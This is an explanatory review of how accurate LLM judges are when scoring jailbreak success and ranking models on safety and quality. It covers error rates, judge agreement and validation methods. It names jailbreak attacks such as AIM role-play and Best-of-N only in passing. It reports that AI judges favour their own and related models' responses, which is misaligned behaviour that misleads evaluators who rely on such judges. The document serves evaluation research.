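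The correction can also be too severe, because precision is measured per response, while an attack succeeds if any one of its responses is harmful. If each flagged response independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason. The reversal is therefore good evidence that false positives can cause the wrong attack to rank first, but weaker evidence that Best-of-N was the least effective.

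### Judges that agreed and were wrong

Without human labels, an evaluator might trust the verdicts on which several judges agree. The researchers tested this with a concordance score for each response,

S = 1 − H(p),

where p is the share of judges that flag the response and H is the binary entropy, which is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and a tie 0. The researchers averaged the scores for each of the 100 requests and compared them with the judges' accuracy. Agreement did not reliably imply correctness. On several requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

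Another test showed that the judges often made the same mistakes. When exactly one of the other three judges was right about a response, the fourth was right only 34 to 45% of the time. When all three were wrong, its accuracy fell further, in one case to 17%. A majority vote can't correct errors that most judges share, just as the juries in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment could not remove a preference for apologies that most members had.

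The researchers collected the 971 responses that at most one judge got right into JudgeStressTest, a test set for future judges. They also released ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests that the judges found easiest. The judges' average accuracy is 70% on those requests, compared with 57% on all 100 in the paper's text or 53% in a figure caption. Some of this gain may not recur, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the gain. Dropping difficult requests also changes what a ranking measures. If the dropped requests mostly involve one kind of harm, a model that is especially prone to it will look safer than it should.

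### A judge with 98.6% accuracy

Judges can do far better under other conditions. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge and had an author check 624 responses without seeing the automated labels. The author considered 366 of them harmful. The judge's final instructions asked whether a response gave usable help with the harmful request, and two earlier sets of instructions did worse on the same responses:

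| Instructions | Accuracy | Harmless responses flagged, out of 258 | Harmful responses missed, out of 366 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT rubric | 90.5% | 29 | 30 |
| Second version | 96.0% | 24 | 1 |
| Final version | 98.6% | 6 | 3 |

The responses came from only three models and two types of attack prompt, a role-play prompt called AIM and a prompt that discourages refusals. Unlike GCG-REINFORCE, neither attack adapts to a judge's verdicts. The final instructions also mention AIM by name and explain how to treat an unfinished role-play that only repeats the user's request, so they suit this sample well and might work less well on an unfamiliar attack. If Guan and colleagues revised the instructions after seeing errors on these same responses, the measured accuracy is also somewhat too high. The audit had only one reviewer, so it can't show how often a second person would have disagreed.

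Guan and colleagues then used the judge to compare safety methods, including on models they had trained to prefer safe responses, but the audit covered only the original models. Under AIM, the judge counted 41.1% of attacks on the original models as successful and 2.7% of attacks on the trained ones. The judge's errors are far too small to explain that difference. But with a false positive rate of 2.3%, the judge would count about 2.3% of attacks as successful even against a model that never complied, so it could not reliably rank two models with success rates as low as 2.7%.

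### Error rates on a safety leaderboard

The models in these two audits are fairly old or small. For newer ones, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report error rates by model. The leaderboard comes from the research organisation FAR.AI and tests whether jailbreaks can get models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Five experts labelled 600 responses, and the team compared the labels with the verdicts of its automated evaluator:

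| Model | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | no harmful responses |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | no harmful responses |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

The evaluator missed almost a quarter of the harmful responses, but Gemini still ranked as safer than Grok because the evaluator missed about the same share from each. In the labelled sample, people labelled 49% of Gemini's responses and 71% of Grok's as harmful, while the evaluator flagged 40% and 55%. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 16, much as it would if the errors were random.

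The evaluator's miss rate varied more between kinds of harm. It missed 33% of harmful responses about biological threats (20 of 60) but 11% of those about cyberattacks (5 of 44), with chemical, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats in between. At these rates, if one model gave 60 harmful responses about biological threats and another gave 60 about cyberattacks, the evaluator would flag 40 from the first and 53 from the second. The true difference in miss rates may be smaller, since these are the highest and lowest of five small groups.

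The table shows the rates after a second review, in which reviewers who saw neither the original labels nor the evaluator's verdicts rechecked all 84 responses on which the two disagreed. They overturned 18 of the labels, including those of all five GPT-5.5 responses that the labellers had marked as harmful. The evaluator had judged all five harmless, so its miss rate on GPT-5.5 was 100% before the review. Nobody reviewed the other 516 responses in this way, so cases where the label and the evaluator were both wrong would not have been corrected. The final error rates are therefore probably a little too low.

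### Disagreement over regulated advice

Judges apply different standards from one another for some kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, published in May 2026, compares six judges on two groups of prompts. One group contained requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The other involved violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

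The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha for whether English responses were safe was 0.60 in the violence group and −0.04 in the advice group. Alpha for whether a response was a refusal was 0.90 in the violence group, so the judges recognised refusals more consistently than they decided what was safe.

Raw agreement on the advice group was still 74%. Much of the disagreement probably came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that it was inappropriate for a language model to give. The other judges passed more of it. If five judges passed every response and the sixth flagged about 80% of them, pairs of judges would agree roughly 74% of the time.

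Haiku's verdicts were moderately stable across paraphrases of the responses (alpha 0.65), so it seems to have applied a different standard rather than choosing at random. GPT-4o mini gave every advice response the same safety label in all six languages. A judge that does this can't distinguish one model from another, though GPT-4o mini's verdicts might vary more on another model's output, since it wrote all the responses being judged.

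This study measures agreement between judges and has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. It also can't show a change in ranking, because only one model wrote the responses. But in an evaluation with many advice prompts, a model that gives financial advice could rank well below one that declines if Haiku is the judge, and about level with it if GPT-4o mini is the judge.

### Why error rates may not hold for other models

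A judge's precision depends on the share of responses that are harmful, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculates that 25% of its best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of cases contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did. Among the responses that Guan and colleagues checked, 92% of those flagged under the StrongREJECT rubric were harmful, compared with 22% of those that the StrongREJECT model flagged in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The two versions of StrongREJECT differ, but a difference in the share of harmful responses could account for much of this gap. A judge with the error rates that Guan and colleagues measured would also have a precision of 22% if only about 3% of all responses were harmful. Applying a precision measured on a less safe model to a safer one would therefore overstate how harmful the safer model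 is.

Some published error rates are calculated over the wrong set of responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, and concludes that its judge is rarely too strict. But these are shares of all 270 responses in the audit, most of which were harmful. Recalculated from the paper's other figures as shares of the harmless and the harmful responses, respectively, both rates are about 13%.

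A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also differ between models, because some responses are harder to classify and models differ in how often they produce them. In the audit of 500 responses in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless responses and missed 3 of 186 harmful ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. Like OpenAI Moderation, which wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, this judge would have a much higher false positive rate for a model that explains its refusals than for one that refuses in a single sentence.

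A judge's error rate can differ widely between models. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares a judge with human labels for hate speech on 100 responses from each of nine models. The judge disagreed with people on 12.4% of the responses overall, but on none from GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS-20b and on only 1% from GPT-3.5. The other six models therefore averaged about 18.5%. For OPT, an older open model, most of the errors were harmless responses that the judge called hateful, which makes OPT look even worse compared with the newer models.

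A judge that usually agrees with human raters can still overestimate attack success on an unusual model. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses. But for one test condition on RWKV, a model with an uncommon architecture, its labels gave a 32.3% attack success rate, far higher than the human labels did.

Differences in error rates don't always change the conclusion. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compares four versions of an image-based attack, and a person labelled 250 responses across them. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would raise one version's success rate by 7.2 percentage points and lower another's by 3.4, but none of the paper's main comparisons would reverse. The gap between those two versions would still change by 10.6 points, which could easily reverse a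 closer result.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested its model ranking by randomly flipping labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on the judge's observed disagreement with people and at higher ones. The rankings stayed close to the original, with average Spearman correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't show that the ranking would withstand systematic errors.

The models at the top of a safety ranking are the hardest to audit. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave no harmful responses in the sample that Timm and colleagues labelled, so it can't show what share of their harmful responses the automated judge would miss. Researchers who need that figure have to estimate it from models like Gemini and Grok, which fail more often and may fail in more obvious ways.

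## Rankings by judges compared with rankings by people

The human rankings in this section's studies measure general response quality, meaning which answers people prefer, rather than safety. The studies are still useful because they compare a judge's whole ranking of models with one made by people and count the models that the judge misplaces. An audit of individual responses can only suggest how a judge's errors might affect a ranking.

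### Good rankings from weak verdicts

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested 48 judge configurations on the responses of 63 models to 500 difficult prompts. Eight were reward models, which developers train to score responses as people would. The other 40 came from ten language models, which each gave verdicts in four ways: a score from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good", a yes-or-no answer on whether the response was good, or a comparison with a response by an older version of GPT-4. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena votes on similar prompts.

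The best configuration, Qwen2.5-72B with the five labels, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 63 models form 1,953 pairs, so at a tau of 0.83 the judge and the voters put about 166 pairs in opposite orders. Several small reward models did about as well as language models many times their size.

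How a judge was asked to give its verdict affected the rankings nearly as much as which model was the judge. Comparing each response with GPT-4's usually produced a worse ranking than scoring it alone, although GPT-4o judged best when making comparisons. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests verdicts on individual pairs of responses, were not always better at ranking models. Some of this mismatch may come from different prompts, or from developers tuning reward models to do well on RewardBench.

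Gera and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how a judge's errors are distributed across models. A test of individual verdicts counts the errors without tracking which models they affect, so it can't distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* found the same gap between verdicts and rankings with newer judges. Eight of them each compared responses in about 25,000 Chatbot Arena battles among 55 models, which gave each model roughly 900 appearances. The study measured agreement on single verdicts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

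kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, if a judge and a voter agree on 48% of battles and chance alone would produce 35%, kappa is 0.13 / 0.65, or 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Four of the eight judges show how differently a judge can do on verdicts, order and Elo scores:

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Spearman correlation with human ranking | Average error in Elo points |
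|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.147 | 0.868 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.968 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.182 | 0.943 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.230 | 0.976 | 55.9 |

Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest kappa of all eight judges, yet its ranking was close to the human one. The Gemma judge ordered the models most accurately but had the second-largest error in Elo scores. An error of 27.5 points makes two equal models appear to win 54% and 46% of their comparisons with each other, and an error of 63.4 points makes the split 59% to 41%.

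### Why the gaps came out too wide

All eight judges tended to rate strong models higher and weak models lower than humans did. This widened the Elo gaps between models, whereas random errors would have shrunk them. In *JuStRank*, Gera and colleagues also found that some judges, which they call decisive, exaggerated the difference between strong and weak models.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* attributes the discrepancy between the judges' rankings and people's to the way verdicts enter the Bradley–Terry fit. The judges scored each response on six criteria from 1 to 10, but the fit used only which response had the higher average, so a win by 9 to 8 counted as much as a win by 8 to 2. If a judge slightly prefers the stronger model's response on most prompts, that model gets full credit for a win on each of them, though many voters would have chosen the other response.

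The remedy replaces each win or loss with a probability that depends on the score difference s:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs)).

The larger the constant β, the smaller the difference needed to count as nearly a full win. With an illustrative β of 0.5, a one-point difference counts as 62% of a win and a six-point difference as 95%. Counting differences as partial wins cut the average error to 17.9 Elo points without any human votes on the model under test.

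The human scores also contain noise, so the judge's gaps are "too wide" only relative to those scores. Each battle has one vote, and voters differ, so the stronger model's human win rate is closer to 50% than it would be if a careful panel judged every battle. A judge that is more consistent than individual voters will produce larger gaps even if it has no bias. The human scale is the right target for predicting how users will vote, but it may not be the right one for estimating how much better one model's answers are.

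### The same battles with five judges

Han and Kim (2026) obtained much less reassuring results in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. Five judges from three companies reassessed 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles among nine models. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. Unlike in *JuStRank*, the judges and the people compared the same responses.

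| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Agreement when the judge named a winner | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Model pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 70% | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 69% | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 64% | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 63% | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 54% | 0.167 | 15 |

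The agreement percentages are estimates from each judge's kappa and tie rate, assuming that people chose the left and right responses equally often. Kappa makes the judges look somewhat worse than they were because the sample excluded battles that voters called ties, so any tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. A judge that declared ties in 15% of battles and matched the voter in the rest would have a kappa of only about 0.74.

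The median kappa was 0.22 and the median tau was 0.67. Han and Kim had predicted that tau would exceed 0.8 despite poor agreement on single verdicts, but the result did not support this. Leaving out GPT-6 Luna raises the median tau only to 0.78.

Part of the difference from the earlier studies comes from the statistic, since tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same two rankings. Haiku, for example, had a tau of 0.889 and a Spearman correlation of 0.967. But Opus and Sonnet each had a Spearman correlation of only 0.783, lower than that of any of the eight judges in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*. Each model appeared in roughly 900 battles in both studies, so the amount of data doesn't explain these lower correlations.

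The more likely explanation is that the nine models were closer in quality. They were all released in 2025 and were the ones with enough battles against each other. A pool of 55 or 63 models contains many pairs with a wide gap in quality, and ordering those pairs correctly raises the correlation even if the judge can't separate the top models. A high correlation over a large leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell a few leading models apart, which is often what the evaluator wants to know.

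Agreement between judges and people also depends on the task. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found Spearman correlations of typically 0.35 or lower between judges and human panels on marketing ideas. Changing the judge often reordered the models there too. On Arena-Hard, where people have no role in scoring, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* notes that changing the judge moved Gemini-2.5 from second to eighth place and its win rate from 79.0% to 49.1%. The leaderboard's stated uncertainty was only 2 to 2.5 percentage points because it covered the choice of prompts but not the choice of judge.

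### Checking one judge with another

An evaluator without human labels might trust a result more if a judge from another company reproduces it. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of models with a clear winner in the human votes. They counted a judge as reaching a conclusion about a pair when the win rate from its verdicts differed significantly from 50%.

| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions reached, out of 23 | Correct conclusions |
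|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of single judges' conclusions were correct, compared with 90% of those that two judges shared. The whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not improve accuracy, because both were wrong about the same pair.

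Using Luna to check Haiku made the results worse. It removed 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions and kept the one wrong conclusion, leaving conclusions for only 35% of the pairs. Without human votes, an evaluator could not tell which of the two situations applied, because agreement between Haiku and Luna looks the same as agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge didn't always make its rankings agree with people's either. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably ranked the two models in the same order as people did on 22 of the 23 pairs, while on 8 pairs it took 50 or more human votes to do so. Even with up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet failed to match the human order reliably on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

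### Telling random from systematic errors

A ranking that differs from the human one doesn't show which kind of error caused the difference. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones, but placed the disagreements at random. For every judge, the real tau fell within the range covering 95% of the simulations.

A rough calculation for Luna shows how this can happen. Luna agreed with voters in about 54% of the battles in which it named a winner. If its disagreements were random, a model that won 60% of human votes against another would win less than 51% of Luna's. With about 120 battles per pair, chance would typically move that figure by about 4 points, enough to reverse the order of many pairs. With only nine models, random errors at this rate can produce almost any ranking.

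Grouping the models by developer gives a clearer answer. Han and Kim took the battles in which exactly one model came from a given company and subtracted the voters' average score for that company's models from the judge's. A positive figure means that the judge favoured the company's models more than people did:

| Judge | Google (1st and 4th with voters) | OpenAI (2nd and 3rd) | Alibaba (5th) | Mistral (6th) | Anthropic (7th to 9th) |
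|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.190 | −0.159 | +0.101 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | +0.091 | +0.002 | −0.169 | −0.154 | +0.072 |
| Haiku 4.5 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.032 | −0.066 | −0.104 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.145 | −0.125 | +0.245 |
| Flash-Lite | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.062 | −0.105 | −0.110 |

Random errors pull every score towards 50%. They would raise the scores of Anthropic's models, which voters ranked last, and lower those of Google's models. The Opus and Sonnet judges scored both companies' models higher than voters did, so at least some of the judges' errors must be systematic. Both judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, whereas voters ranked it seventh.

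Han and Kim report that Flash-Lite, a Google model, favours its own company's models, but the table suggests a different explanation. Haiku, an Anthropic model, favoured Google's models almost as much. Both judges raised the four models that voters liked most and lowered the rest, as we would expect if the judges' preferences matched the voters' but were more consistent. Opus and Sonnet are stronger evidence of a preference for related models, because they raised Anthropic's models against the voters' opinion. But that preference can't be the whole explanation, since Luna favoured Anthropic's models far more than Anthropic's own judges did.

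### What the human votes can't settle

The human reference for each battle is one user's vote. In battles where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. The judges may share a bias (panels of judges often make correlated errors), or the voter may have made an unusual choice that most other people would also reject. One vote per battle isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

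The votes also don't measure correctness. Voters may prefer an impressive answer that contains a false claim, and a judge that rejects the answer because of that claim is then scored as wrong. This could explain why Opus and Sonnet matched voters less well than the cheaper Haiku, but Han and Kim did not test this explanation.

The study also ranks only nine models, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes tau by 0.056. The finding about checking one judge with another depends almost entirely on Luna. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly before answering, and Han and Kim don't know whether the model or the setting caused Luna's poor results. They also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for reasons they describe as logistical.

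### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge is most suspect when it wrote some of the responses itself. Han and Kim describe an analysis of this that the team behind Chatbot Arena published in September 2026. Twelve models judged 1,460 battles from that year, and most of them favoured their own responses and those of other models from the same family. The judges also agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. When all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed in only 60.6% of those battles.

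A judge that favors its own responses mostly misplaces one model, itself. Suppose ten equally good models are all compared with each other and one of them is also the judge. If the judge adds 10 percentage points to its own win rate in every pairing, it leads each of the others by about 70 Elo points, but the others remain level. If the judge favors every model in its family, they all move up and could fill the top of the ranking. Excluding the judge's family avoids this, but it can discard a lot of data. In Han and Kim's sample, excluding models from the judge's own company would have removed 31 to 63% of the battles.

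The simplest measure of a judge's preference for its own responses compares the scores it gives them with the scores it gives others. This can overestimate the preference because, as Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface*, a strong model's responses may deserve higher scores. They therefore compare the judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that apparent self-preference may reflect a judge's inability to solve the question. A judge that gets a maths question wrong and then prefers its own answer to another model's right one might have preferred the same wrong answer from any model. A fair test compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers to the same questions. They estimate that accounting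 for this could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%.

However, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that several judges strongly favoured their own responses even though they were good at telling better responses from worse ones. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) found that judges also favour "student" models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. That link is harder to detect because a student can come from a different company and have a different name.

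How much judges favour models from their own family seems to depend on the task. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models score stories and found that they favoured stories written by models from their own family only slightly.

### Circular preferences and the choice of opponent

Comparing every model with one fixed opponent is safe under uniform random errors, but it can fail if the judge's preferences are non-transitive. In the simplest case, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If C is the fixed opponent, B looks better than A, even though the judge prefers A when comparing the two directly.

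In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for circles, in which a judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A, among 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts. On individual prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts formed a circle in 4 to 8% of cases, most often when the three models were close in quality. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23%. Position bias caused some of the circles, but GPT-4 Turbo also produced them on prompts where the order of the responses didn't affect its preferences.

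The circles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts, and no three models formed a circle in overall win rates when they included both response orders. A milder inconsistency remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, so they should have done equally well against any third model. But GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of comparisons against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%. Against Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4 Turbo won 67%.

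Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models. These figures probably overstate the effect of circular preferences. AlpacaEval has about 800 prompts, so chance could easily produce a one-point difference like the one against Llama-3-70B, and closely matched models would swap places even with a perfectly consistent judge.

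Running every pair and fitting the Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Kendall's tau rose from 0.82 to 0.86, which means about four fewer of the 190 pairs were in the wrong order. This is a small gain for many extra comparisons. Xu and colleagues got nearly the same result by matching each new model only with opponents near its current rating, which requires about four or five opponents instead of twenty.

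### Smooth rankings from inconsistent verdicts

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that an Elo ranking can be stable even when the judges' verdicts mean little. They studied four judges on Arena-Hard. For every comparison, each judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If a judge followed this rubric, its five ratings should largely determine its verdict.

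The judges' ratings on the five criteria often did not explain their overall verdicts. The ratings left unexplained 26% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts and about 90% of the variation in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. Most of the criteria also produced similar model rankings, with correlations above 0.93. Yet after the Elo calculation, the same five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the final ranking. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the Elo step makes the rankings look more stable than they are.

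Averaging alone can produce most of the jump to 99.8%, so the jump is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose real differences between models account for only 10% of the variation in single verdicts and the rest is independent noise. Averaging over Arena-Hard's 500 prompts would remove most of that noise, and the real differences would then account for about 98% of the variation in the models' scores. The resulting ranking would deserve some trust.

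But the unexplained variation may be systematic rather than random. If the judge responds to a feature that the rubric doesn't mention and that some models show more often than others, averaging preserves the feature's effect, and the ranking looks just as stable. Feuer and colleagues are therefore right that stability is not evidence of validity. Their analysis can't show how much of the unexplained variation is harmful, because it compares the judges with their own rubric and not with people.

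### From quality to safety

The calculations apply to safety rankings more reliably than the reported correlations do. Errors concentrated on one model or family distort safety and quality rankings in the same way, but a judge's correlation of 0.9 on quality poorly predicts how well it would rank models on safety.

One reason is that far fewer safety comparisons have a winner. Every battle in Han and Kim's sample had one, so even a mediocre judge had many chances to get the order right. If model A responds harmfully to 2% of prompts and model B to 4%, and they fail on unrelated prompts, only about 58 comparisons in 1,000 contain one harmful and one harmless response. The rest should be ties, and if a judge picks winners in them based on style, those picks could easily outweigh its verdicts on the 58.

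Safety was also the weakest of the five criteria in Feuer and colleagues' analysis. Some judges rated it less consistently, and many responses received no safety rating. This is partly because most questions on a general benchmark don't raise a safety issue. A judge's good record on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise harm.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that when responses have only two grades, such as harmful and harmless, the true ranking can be recovered as long as the judge behaves the same way towards every model. With three or more grades, that condition is not enough. Suppose 0 means harmless, 1 mildly harmful and 2 severely harmful. If 10% of model A's responses are severely harmful and the rest harmless, its average is 0.20. If 15% of model B's are mildly harmful and the rest harmless, its average is 0.15, so B is safer. A judge that marks half of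 all mildly harmful responses as severe, and makes no other mistakes, gives B an average of 0.225 and ranks it below A.

A judge may also favour related models on safety without preferring their writing. Companies set their own standards for what a chatbot should refuse, and a judge may apply its developer's standard to every model it assesses. Claude Haiku 4.5's unusual strictness about regulated advice could be an example.

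## How to validate a judge before ranking models

A judge that ranks models well on general quality may still rank them badly on safety, so evaluators need to test it on responses from the safety evaluation itself. Many of the steps below guard against problems that weakened earlier audits.

### Fix the rule, then the judge

Evaluators should write down a definition of "safer" before anyone labels a response. The definition has to cover whether evasion counts as well as harm, when a pair is a tie, and how to handle off-topic and cut-off responses. If people and the judge follow different rules, as they did on ties in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, their disagreements don't show whether the judge makes mistakes.

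The rule also needs an option for unclear cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies ratings where more than one answer is reasonable. If annotators can only choose "harmful" or "harmless", someone who finds both answers defensible has to pick one, and the label doesn't show that they found both defensible. A third option, such as "could be either", records this. In simulations for an early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, one rating per response with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

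Evaluators should then keep the judge's model version, instructions, temperature and threshold constant. These settings are easy to overlook. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute, called its judge without setting a temperature. The provider silently used 1.0, and borderline responses switched between pass and fail across identical runs. If evaluators later revise the instructions to remove errors they have seen, they need a fresh sample to measure the final error rates.

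### Sample every model and every kind of response

The sample needs responses from every model in the ranking, because a judge's error rates can differ between models. It should also cover plain refusals, evasive and off-topic responses, partial compliance and full compliance.

A judge's error rate often differs between models because the models give different types of responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of plain refusals and 14% of refusals that explain the danger. A model that explains the danger in 20% of its refusals would have a false positive rate of 3.6%, while one that does so in 80% would have a rate of 11.4%. If the judge's error rate for each type is the same for all models, evaluators can estimate those rates from labels pooled across models, then weight them by each model's mix of types. This requires fewer labels than estimating each model's error rate separately, but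 it misses errors that depend on something else about a model, such as its vocabulary.

Validating a judge requires human labels on responses it passed as well as those it flagged. Without labels on the passed responses, evaluators can count the judge's false alarms but not the harmful responses it missed.

Annotators should not see which model wrote a response or what the judge decided. Someone who expects a well-known model to be safe may read its borderline answers more generously, which would bias the labels in that model's favour. Models sometimes name themselves or their developer, so evaluators should mask those mentions. They should also show the responses in random order.

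### Report two error rates for each model

Two judges with the same accuracy can make quite different mistakes. Dev and colleagues tested judges on edited records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Half of the records contained a violation that the judge was supposed to notice:

| Judge | Accuracy | Violations missed, out of 16 | Other records flagged, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 5 | 1 |
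| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 2 | 4 |

If the same error rates held in an evaluation where 5% of responses are harmful, the Claude judge would flag 9% of responses and classify about 93% of all responses correctly. The Gemini judge would flag 28% and classify about 76% correctly. The samples are too small to establish that the two judges differ, but the example shows that accuracy on a balanced test doesn't predict accuracy when harm is rare.

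A judge can also agree with people equally often on two models and still heavily bias the comparison between them. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of model A's responses and 90% of model B's. If all its errors on A are harmful responses it marks as safe, and all its errors on B are safe responses it marks as harmful, A looks 10 percentage points safer than it is and B looks 10 points less safe. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with an interval for each.

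### How many labels each model needs

To estimate an error rate near p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, evaluators need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

labelled responses. For a false negative rate near 10% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. All 138 have to be harmful responses from the model in question. If 10% of its responses are harmful, annotators would have to read about 1,380 randomly chosen responses to find that many. If only 1% are harmful, they would have to read about 13,800.

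Comparing a judge's false negative rates on two models is even harder. With 138 harmful responses from each model, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so rates of 10% and 15% would be hard to tell apart.

The formula fails when people find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of responses checked. On the FAR.AI leaderboard, the evaluator flagged none of the 100 harmless responses from Claude Opus 4.7, so its false positive rate on that model could be as high as about 3%.

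When harm is rare, a ranking is usually more sensitive to the false positive rate than to the false negative rate. If a share h of a model's responses is harmful, the judge flags

h × sensitivity + (1 − h) × false positive rate.

If 2% of a model's responses are harmful, a 5-point change in the judge's sensitivity changes the share it flags by 0.1 points, while a 1-point change in its false positive rate changes that share by almost a point. Estimating a false positive rate near 2% to within 1 point takes about 750 harmless responses, which are easy to find in a safe model's output. For very safe models, most of the labelling budget should probably go to estimating the false positive rate.

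A rough estimate of the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful responses it flags) is necessary for each model, because a large difference in sensitivity between models can reverse their ranking. Suppose 2% of model A's responses and 4% of model B's are harmful. If the judge misses 10% of A's harmful responses and 60% of B's, and makes no other errors, it flags 1.8% of A's responses and 1.6% of B's, so B looks safer.

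### Oversampling and reweighting

Evaluators can save labels by sampling more heavily from responses that are likely to be harmful, then weighting the results to match the whole evaluation. Suppose a judge flags 300 of a model's 10,000 responses. Annotators label half of the flagged responses but only one in twenty of the rest:

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in total |
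|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 150 | 100 | 200 |
| Passed | 9,700 | 485 | 5 | 100 |

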